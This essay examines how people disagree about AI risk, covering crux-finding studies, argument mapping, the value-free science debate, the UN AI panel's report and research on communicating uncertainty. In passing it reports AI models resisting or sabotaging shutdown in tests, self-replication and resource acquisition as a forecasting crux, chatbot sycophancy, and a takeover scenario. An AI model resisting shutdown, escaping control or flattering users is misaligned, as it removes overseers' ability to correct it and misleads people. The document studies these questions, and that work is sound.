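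| If C doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

Each person's estimates are internally consistent. Ann's 20% is one-third of 40% plus two-thirds of 10%, and Bob's 1% is one-tenth of 5.5% plus nine-tenths of 0.5%.

C matters a great deal to both of them. If they learn that it has happened, both become more worried, but the gap between them almost doubles. If it doesn't happen, the gap halves.

The result also depends on how you measure the gap. Ann's estimate is now 20 times Bob's. If C happens, it will be about seven times his, so they will be closer in relative terms. If C doesn't happen, it will still be 20 times his.

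Ann and Bob both expect the gap to shrink on average, Ann to 17.8 percentage points and Bob to 12. Each expects the other's estimate to move on average, but not their own, which already takes both possibilities into account. Bob thinks C is improbable, so he expects Ann to become less worried, while Ann thinks C is more likely than Bob does, so she expects him to become more worried. If they agreed on the probability of C but kept their present estimates of the harm, the average gap could not fall below 19 points. CFAR's rule that the two people must disagree about B is therefore essential.

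### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most thorough search for cruxes about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

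For eight weeks the participants made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which a person from each side summarised the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI.

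Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the sceptics' best arguments.

### Scoring the cruxes

The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about what will happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out how likely participants would think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen.

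They scored each question on its *value of information*, which is how much a person can expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty. Their published figures fit a standard formula. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The value of a question is a person's uncertainty now, minus their average uncertainty once they know the answer. A perfect question would remove all of it, so the researchers also give each score as a percentage of that maximum. C would be an excellent question by this measure, worth about 12% of the maximum to Ann and 11% to Bob. In the real study, the median participant's best question was worth 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

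A separate score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

The researchers illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find these abilities, the gap will grow to 30.3 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly move. If they don't, it will shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a probability of 15% and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an expected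 gap of about 21.7 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, apparently because they applied a score of 5.35%, calculated on a logarithmic scale, directly to the gap in percentage points. Either way, one of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in eight weeks should narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by only about one point.

Most of that narrowing would come from the evaluators finding nothing, which would reassure the concerned group. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if the evaluators did find these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening.

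Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean, even though they had agreed on the wording of the question. Some of the concerned group said it would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic objected that models might have the abilities "only barely".

### Whose minds would have to change?

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, while the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates.

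Deferring to people who know more can be sensible, but this kind of crux gives us nothing to measure. The question about alignment researchers was also the most likely to push the groups apart. A concerned participant called Riley would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried, and rise to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire wouldn't move in either case, and thought there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would become less worried. So the researchers probably won't change their minds, and Riley will end up even further from Claire.

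Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. Identifying such questions may be the most practical benefit of looking for cruxes, since people can stop arguing about things that wouldn't change their minds. But participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of these questions, and some may have scored badly because of their wording. Two of the six were about whether AI systems will tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, a topic both groups considered important.

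All but one of the questions run until 2030, and the other runs until 2070. Apparently no one has published a follow-up showing which have been answered early or whether anyone has changed their view. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which may have settled a question about novel mathematics, depending on its exact terms. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, so the result should make little difference to them.

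A follow-up would be useful because the scores depend on what people in 2023 thought would change their minds. Someone who expected a quiet decade to reassure them might find new reasons to worry, and a sceptic might dismiss a finding they had said would alarm them. A written record of what they expected would at least make these shifts easier to notice.

### What the two groups learned about their disagreement

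The project did reveal a good deal about why the groups disagree. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI halving the human population or making most people miserable, the median estimate of the risk was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups differed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

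They also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. An experiment could show whether a particular model is dangerous, but it would be much harder to design one that settled how far to trust theory.

### Mapping a debate from its transcripts

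In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without involving the people who disagree. The study covers what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They released it in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their results. The models labelled every premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They also filled in unstated premises, which they found in the arguments for 76% of the conclusions. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a conflict a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

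The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The table shows how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments and how often it was a root of disagreement. Definitions make up the rest.

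| Type of premise | Extinction risk: premises | Extinction risk: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

In both debates, the speakers cited many facts but disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. They seem to accept much of the same evidence and draw different inferences from it. If so, publishing more facts won't do much to settle the argument unless they bear on a disputed cause or forecast.

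Koçak and colleagues also studied a debate about AI and human relationships. They write in the abstract that values and definitions play a "distinctively larger role" there. Values appeared among the disagreements 7.8 percentage points more often than expected, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to +20.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They report the interval in the results but not in the abstract.

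A disputed premise isn't necessarily a crux. A guest may mention a fact because it sounds persuasive and keep the same opinion after learning it is false. The models were used to assess whether settling one conflict would dissolve another, not whether it would change the speaker's mind. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding where two arguments conflict.

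The guests on one technology podcast may also disagree about different things from legislators or the public. Koçak and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's project as independent support for their view that values are not the main source of disagreement. This support is weak because the project asked how likely a catastrophe was, not what to do about it, so differences in values were unlikely to appear.

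They otherwise make modest claims for the method. They describe their goal as helping observers understand a debate, not reconciling the people in it. An official choosing a policy may benefit from knowing that two experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, even if neither expert ever changes their mind.

### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the risk

People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

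Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the harm that Ann and Bob worry about, and both consider only expected cost. Both should want it now if it costs less than 1% of the damage the harm would do, but only Ann should want it now if it costs 3%.

Event C could settle that dispute, even though it would widen the gap between their estimates. If C happens, the gap grows to 34.5 points, but Bob's estimate rises to 5.5% and both of them want to buy the safeguard. If C doesn't happen, the gap shrinks to 9.5 points, but they still disagree about the safeguard because Bob's estimate is only 0.5%.

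## Can research on AI risk be kept apart from advocacy?

Researchers can leave recommendations out of a report on AI risk, and two large international assessments have mostly done so. Values are harder to leave out because they affect which risks researchers study, how researchers word their findings and how much evidence they want before calling a model safe.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that value judgements are part of scientific work itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. Rudner thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

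The argument applies easily to a claim that a model's risk is "low". Imagine that evaluators have to report either "low" or "high", and their evidence leaves a 4% chance that the risk is high. Wrongly reporting "low" could lead to a disaster, while wrongly reporting "high" would delay a useful product. If false reassurance is *F* times as bad as a false alarm, and *p* is the probability that the risk is high, "low" is the better report only when

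*p* < 1/(1 + *F*).

Two evaluators who agree on the evidence and on the 4% estimate should still report different results if they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. One who thinks false reassurance is 9 times as bad as a false alarm has a limit of 10% and should report "low", while one who thinks it is 99 times as bad has a limit of 1% and should report "high".

The philosopher Heather Douglas goes further and calls value-free science a bad ideal, particularly in fields that inform public policy. One of Douglas's main examples is research on whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer. Wrongly concluding that they do may lead regulators to shut down useful industries, while wrongly concluding that they don't leaves the public exposed to a poison. Douglas argues that scientists who know people will act on their findings are responsible for considering these consequences.

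Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, considers this a stronger argument than Rudner's. A scientist could settle a doubtful case by rolling a die, and it isn't obvious what values that would express. But rolling a die would clearly be irresponsible if lives depended on the answer.

The problem also arises long before researchers reach a conclusion. Researchers studying dioxins had to interpret ambiguous data and choose a statistical threshold, and researchers studying AI have to decide whether a borderline answer counts as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues showed that such choices can more than triple the reported rate of misalignment.

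### Stating the uncertainty instead

Betz agrees that the argument works if scientists have to give a plain answer, but denies that they have to. They can report a range, try several models, vary the statistical threshold and publish all the results. In the example, the evaluators can report a 4% chance that the risk is high and let officials decide whether that is acceptable.

Betz wants this because he thinks elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. An evaluator who applies a 1% limit without disclosing it has decided how much danger everyone else should accept.

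Douglas anticipated this reply. The 4% could also be wrong, so someone has to decide whether it is accurate enough to publish. If the true figure might be 2% or 8%, reporting 4% means deciding that the difference doesn't matter. Douglas argues that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment".

Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The evaluators could give a range of 1% to 15%, or write only that they can't rule out a high risk. Betz wants advisers to report statements as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", and an admission of ignorance can meet that standard.

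Betz's strategy reduces the role of values, but it can leave claims too weak to guide decisions. "We can't rule out a high risk" is true of nearly every powerful model, so it wouldn't help an official choose between two of them. The strategy also still depends on values, because people set the threshold for "reasonable doubt" partly by how harmful a mistake would be. Courts, for example, demand stronger proof to imprison someone than to award damages. Still, this judgement will affect far fewer decisions when the choice is between a range of 1–15% and one of 1–20% than when it is between "low" and "high".

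Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists have to communicate. In company risk reports, for example, evaluators have to round their estimates if the only permitted ratings are "very low", "low" and so on. An estimate close to a boundary could be rounded either way, and rounding down is the more dangerous mistake. Evaluators could print the number as well, but a headline or a minister's briefing may have room only for the word.

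Betz's main example of good practice is the IPCC's guidance note, because it lets authors make weaker claims when they know less. He accepts that the reports themselves may fall short, and that scientists may lack the time or money to find every uncertainty, so he treats value-free science as an ideal to approach. The IPCC authors interviewed by Gundersen in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* also saw it as a guiding ideal. Philosophers are more sceptical, and Brown describes opposition to the ideal as the view of most specialists. Stegenga defends the ideal in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, arguing that scientists can use the scientific method to gradually remove their prejudices.

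The two camps disagree less in practice than in theory. Betz points out that Douglas also recommends stating conclusions conditionally, so that readers can see which values they depend on. With a 4% chance of high risk, the evaluators could write, "Treat this risk as low only if you think false reassurance is less than 24 times as bad as a false alarm." Readers would then know which value judgement they have to make, and could make it themselves.

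### Advocates and honest brokers

Officials who are given a probability still need to know what they could do about it. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes several roles for experts who advise on policy, including the *issue advocate*, who tries to narrow the choice to a preferred option, and the *honest broker*, who sets out a range of options and explains what each would involve.

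Pielke also warns about stealth advocacy, in which experts present a policy they favour as though the science alone required it. "The evidence shows that this model must not be released" is an example, because that conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

For the model with a 4% chance of high risk, an honest broker might compare the likely risks and drawbacks of a full release, a release to a few monitored customers and a delay for more tests. But somebody has to choose the options, and the list favours developers if it leaves out "stop building such models" or their opponents if it contains only bans and pauses. The broker can at least explain how they drew up the list and ask people on both sides what is missing.

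A text can also push readers towards a policy without recommending it. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, says that one of the three purposes of intelligence analysis is to persuade people to act. Analysts don't tell officials what to do, but they present information so that officials reach the same conclusion the analysts did. A senior American officer calls this "ethical persuasion". It is easy to defend when the conclusion is that an attack is likely. But if an analyst privately wants an export ban and arranges the evidence to make one seem inevitable, the report is advocacy even though it recommends nothing.

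Researchers can also advise in one place and campaign in another. Pielke accused the climate scientists James Hansen and Stephen Schneider of mixing science with political advocacy in their books. Betz (2010), in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, calls the accusations "highly misguided". Betz defends value-free research but evidently doesn't take that to mean scientists should stay silent about policy.

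### Two reports without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* does not recommend policies, but writing it still required choosing which risks to cover. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, explaining that these are especially uncertain and that other groups, including the UN panel, cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible, but someone who read only the 2026 edition could conclude that privacy has become less important.

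The UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The table classifies statements from the panel's report. The first four come from the executive summary and the last two from later chapters.

| Statement | Type of claim |
|---|---|
| "over a billion people now use conversational AI weekly" | Evidence, though the figure is an estimate |
| In laboratories, AI systems "violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down" | Evidence that they broke the instructions, and an inference about why |
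| "rapid, unchecked deployment of the technology at scale also presents considerable risks" | Inference, with a value judgement in "considerable" |
| "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance" | Inference about what is needed to reach a goal |
| "agentic AI is a step change that demands action" | Advocacy |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Advocacy |

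The sentence about good governance is the hardest to classify. Most readers will take it as advice because nearly everyone wants the benefits of AI without the risks, even though it doesn't tell governments to do anything. It is also unclear what would count against it. If "good governance" means whatever secures the benefits and limits the risks, the sentence is true by definition. If it means particular laws or institutions, the panel needs evidence that those work, but elsewhere it says that the real-world effects of existing governance measures are rarely assessed.

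The last two statements are recommendations by any ordinary standard, and the panel makes others. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, argues against banning all access to generative AI for minors, and calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. These may all be good ideas, but a panel that the UN created has an obvious reason to be especially careful about the last one.

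The panel could have given governments the same information without choosing for them. Instead of naming the "most urgent" shift, it might have written: "Rules about individual posts don't change the algorithms that determine who sees them. A government that wants to reduce manipulation could regulate those algorithms too, which would limit how companies design their products." A reader who cares more about companies' freedom can accept this and still oppose the regulation.

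At the launch in July 2026, the panel's co-chairs explained why they avoid recommendations. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, Bengio said that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that the truth "gets distorted" when the two mix. He thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said this restraint makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

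A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent years describing climate change, and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had set up a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss policy, and that he and many of his colleagues take part in policy debates elsewhere. His reply answers the charge that the scientists are avoiding policy, but not the worry that governments will read the evidence and do nothing.

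The co-chairs found it hard to stay within their role in conversation. When a reporter asked what would improve the evidence, Bengio said this was a request for a recommendation, then argued for more investment in independent research. Ressa handled a similar moment well by telling reporters, "This is me speaking not as a panel chair," before she said that citizens should get involved if governments fail to act.

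### "Do not wait"

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the same event. According to the official text of his remarks in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew "a single lesson", that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have over it. He then told governments, "Do not wait." He left before the co-chairs spoke, citing respect for the panel's independence.

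Guterres is a political leader, and he presents the advice as his own by calling it "my message". But the advice doesn't follow from the panel's evidence alone. Under the evidence dilemma, waiting and acting early both carry risks. Guterres chose between them, which requires a judgement about which mistake is worse, as Rudner argued.

Some accounts of the launch did not preserve the distinction. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) attributed the view that "the moment to act is now" to the panel itself and called this the report's conclusion. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* described the panel as calling for investment and for governments to protect human rights. The panel is partly responsible, since it wrote that one development "demands action".

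The co-chairs also published their own message, which is much blunter than the report. They wrote that the race for competitive advantage is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". The United Nations called this a "personal message" in its press release, but gave the same web address for it as for the report. Even a critic who had read the report closely described the message as the co-chairs' "introductory letter". Personal views would be easier to recognise if the co-chairs published them somewhere else.

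### Can neutral wording be political?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel engaged in politics by trying to be neutral. The argument starts from the definition of AI. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The UN panel's definition covers systems that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention objectives or who sets them.

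Salvaggio finds the same omission elsewhere. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. Salvaggio objects that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on people's ratings, and that executives then released the models. The wording affects which remedies come to mind. A government might warn users about a bad habit that chatbots simply develop, but it might regulate training if companies' methods encourage the habit.

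This is a good criticism of the sentence, but the panel could have fixed it by describing the facts more fully, without taking a political position. It could have written, "Developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them." Salvaggio's own comparison supports this, because the IPCC's attribution of global warming to human activity is a scientific finding.

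Salvaggio goes too far in writing that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The panel names companies that dominate the supply of AI chips, says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards, and describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio also claims that warnings about human extinction work as free advertising for the industry. That is an inference about the effect of the warnings, and there is no data in the article to support it.

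### Arguing openly

Some writers don't try to be neutral. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and call for an international halt. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. It has two endings, a race that ends in catastrophe and a slowdown that humanity survives. Kokotajlo and his colleagues present it mainly as a forecast, but a story this alarming can persuade people to act even if it contains no recommendations.

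Readers of the book know that it is meant to convince them, so they can look for the evidence on the other side. Readers of a campaigner's report with a neutral title may not realize that it has the same aim. But being open about the aim doesn't make the book's conclusion more certain, and its title is still an inference about systems that nobody has built. Almost everyone shares the value behind the recommendation, that human extinction would be terrible, so most of the dispute is about whether the inference is right.

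Critics have concentrated on the inferences. A physicist writing as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the forecast relied on faster-than-exponential growth with little justification. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present a philosophical argument as a certainty, and that *AI 2027* extrapolates from speculation. El Louadi wants governments to focus on "observable" risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power, instead of "speculative" ones, such as misaligned superintelligence.

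El Louadi's own labels don't always match the evidence, though. One chart shows an "observed" line of smooth progress, which is supposed to prove that AI hasn't begun to accelerate its own development. According to the text, El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes smooth progress, not from test results, so it was almost bound to be smooth. El Louadi also lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" among the "observable" risks, but that figure is a forecast.

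Another chart shows annual gains on the MMLU test falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

Some of the article is also out of date. According to the UN panel, a combined index of about 40 tests rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards, and AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code. Together, these figures make the "speculative" label less convincing than it was in 2025, though they don't prove that AI will improve itself without human help.

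El Louadi also writes that warnings about extinction serve mainly as an "ideological distraction" from corporate power. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure whether people who hear such warnings care less about present harms. El Louadi cites other critics instead. Sceptical articles can mix evidence, inference and advocacy as much as alarming ones do.

### Should regulators wait for stronger evidence?

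Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, said in 2025 that AI policy should rest on "science, not science fiction". Few people would disagree, but the slogan leaves open how much scientific evidence a regulator needs before acting.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to calls to base AI policy on evidence. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and suggest 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

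The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that everyone who wants more evidence is acting in bad faith. The warnings proved right in both cases, so a fair test of the argument would also include feared technologies that turned out to be fairly safe, where early restrictions may have done more harm than good.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to argue about. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of being needed, in which case it prevents $100 million of harm. A free study would show within a year whether it is needed, and the government could then buy it to prevent any remaining harm.

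| Share of the harm that occurs during the year | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | 0.2 × ($50 million + $10 million) = $12 million |
| 10% | $10 million | 0.2 × ($10 million + $10 million) = $4 million |

The evidence today is the same in both rows, but it is better to act now in one and to wait in the other. The choice depends on how much damage a delay would do, whether the study would really settle the question, and whether a government could easily repeal a bad rule. "We need more evidence" and "we can't afford to wait" are both incomplete arguments unless the speaker addresses these points.

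Measures that produce evidence may appeal to both sides because they can improve the eventual decision, whichever way it goes. They still cost money, and someone can oppose them without opposing science. Casper also helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no recommendations. Arguing for a policy in a separate paper, under one's own name, is a practical way to both report evidence and advocate without presenting the advice as the group's finding.

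### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Scientists may avoid recommending policies because they fear that people will stop trusting their research. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this happens with 1,235 Americans. Each read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a social media post, which ranged from reporting a scientific finding to calling for a specific policy.

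The scientist lost credibility by calling for more nuclear power stations, but not by urging action on climate change or asking for limits on emissions from coal power stations. None of the posts changed people's trust in climate scientists in general. The experiment suggests that the choice of policy matters more than advocacy itself, but it used only two specific policies. It also can't show whether the nuclear post reduced credibility because people disliked nuclear power or because they were surprised that a climate scientist supported it.

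Studies of party politics have found larger losses of trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, showed the endorsement to some of 4,260 Americans. Donald Trump's supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less, trusted scientists in general less, and were less likely to ask for the journal's articles on vaccines. The endorsement hardly changed the views of Biden's supporters.

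Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked Americans to rate invented profiles of scientists who had posted political messages online. People found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and credibility fell as the messages became more partisan in either direction.

These results don't necessarily contradict Kotcher's. People learn which side a scientist is on when the scientist supports a candidate, but they may already have assumed that a climate scientist supports limits on coal emissions. Cologna and colleagues (2021) also found that majorities of German and American citizens supported policy advocacy by climate researchers, but people who say in a survey that they approve of advocacy in principle may still react badly when a scientist advocates something they oppose.

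None of these studies was about AI. Kotcher's experiment is probably the closest guide, because a researcher who calls for a pause in AI development is recommending a policy, not a party. Its result for nuclear power suggests that the reaction would depend on the proposal. Researchers could test this by showing people the same finding about a dangerous model with no advice, with a call for more testing or with a call for a ban. They should measure trust in the finding separately from trust in the researcher. A reader who learns that a scientist wants a ban has good reason to check whether the scientist left out contrary studies, but no reason to think that the model behaved differently in the test.

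## Does marking uncertainty change what policymakers do?

An uncertainty label on a claim about AI risk could change how much an official trusts the report, whether they repeat its caveats to others, how sure they are of the claim, or what they decide. Most of the research is about trust, and most of the participants are members of the public.

Giving a numerical range seems to reduce readers' trust in a writer only slightly. Only a minority of the caveats in press releases reach the news. Officials pay too little attention to margins of error, though in one fictional scenario they were more cautious when they read probabilities expressed as numbers. No published study appears to show that an uncertainty label changed a real policy decision.

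### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Researchers who want to influence policy may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, India's tigers or global temperatures. In the unemployment version, some people saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average ratings across the three topics.

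| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range didn't significantly reduce either kind of trust, while the sentence reduced both. In the pooled results of the four online experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. One experiment used migration figures, and people's views on immigration didn't affect how they responded to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI risk.

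The numerical range in these experiments gave readers more information than the verbal phrase did, so the results don't show that numbers are better than words at conveying the same information. The range put the true figure within about 5% of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" left the size of the possible error unclear. A reader who trusted the number less after seeing the vaguer wording may have reacted sensibly.

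Later studies have had mostly similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how many older COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026), Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of those studies used fictional settings with no real communicator, so they can't show how people react to an AI company they already distrust.

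Trust can also survive because readers haven't taken in the uncertainty. In another of Kerr and colleagues' experiments, some British participants read a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, and others also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The two groups thought the number was about equally certain. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around the unemployment figure, which made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought it was. A writer on AI risk who gives a very wide range should probably explain in words how wide it is and why that matters.

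Reporting that experts disagree seems riskier than giving a range. The studies covered by *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* never found a benefit from reporting disagreement, while error ranges and probabilities had either a positive effect or none. The harm may be slight, though, since *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) puts the effect of reporting disagreement at −0.12 standard deviations. Experts disagree a great deal about AI risk, and an effect this small is a poor reason to hide that disagreement.

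Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust when the evidence changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines were less effective than a government representative had stated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose original message had acknowledged uncertainty. Findings about AI models can go out of date within months, so writers on AI risk may need this protection more than writers in most other fields.

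### Do caveats survive in the news?

An official who learns about a study from the news will see its caveats only if journalists repeat them. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether changing press releases would help. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases about health research before publication. The researchers randomly chose which releases to suggest changes to, then examined the 2,257 resulting news stories.

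Many health studies find a correlation without showing that one thing causes the other. For press releases about these studies, the researchers suggested cautious wording, such as "drinking wine may increase cancer risk", or a caveat that the study couldn't establish a cause. Each release could receive either kind of suggestion, both or neither, and the press offices could reject them.

Caveats about cause and effect, or similar statements, appeared in 15% of news stories when the researchers had suggested one for the press release and in 10% when they hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trial was a weak test of what caveats do, because press offices rejected many of the suggestions and had already put caveats in some of the other releases. About 40% of the releases with a suggestion contained such a statement, compared with 17% of those without.

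Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by what they contained. When a release had a caveat or similar statement, 20% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with under 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, and press offices that add caveats may differ in other ways. Still, journalists work from press releases and almost never added a caveat themselves, so many of those who included one probably copied it from the release.

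The two results are compatible. If journalists repeat a caveat one time in five, a gap of 23 percentage points between the groups of releases should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found. But both news percentages are higher than this calculation predicts, so it doesn't fully explain the data.

Caution may be more likely to reach readers when it is in the claim itself than when it is in a separate caveat. For studies that couldn't establish a cause, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Writers could therefore put the uncertainty in the sentence that journalists are most likely to copy. "Some models sabotaged a shutdown in a test with conflicting instructions" is harder to misreport than "AI models resist shutdown" followed by a paragraph on the test's limits.

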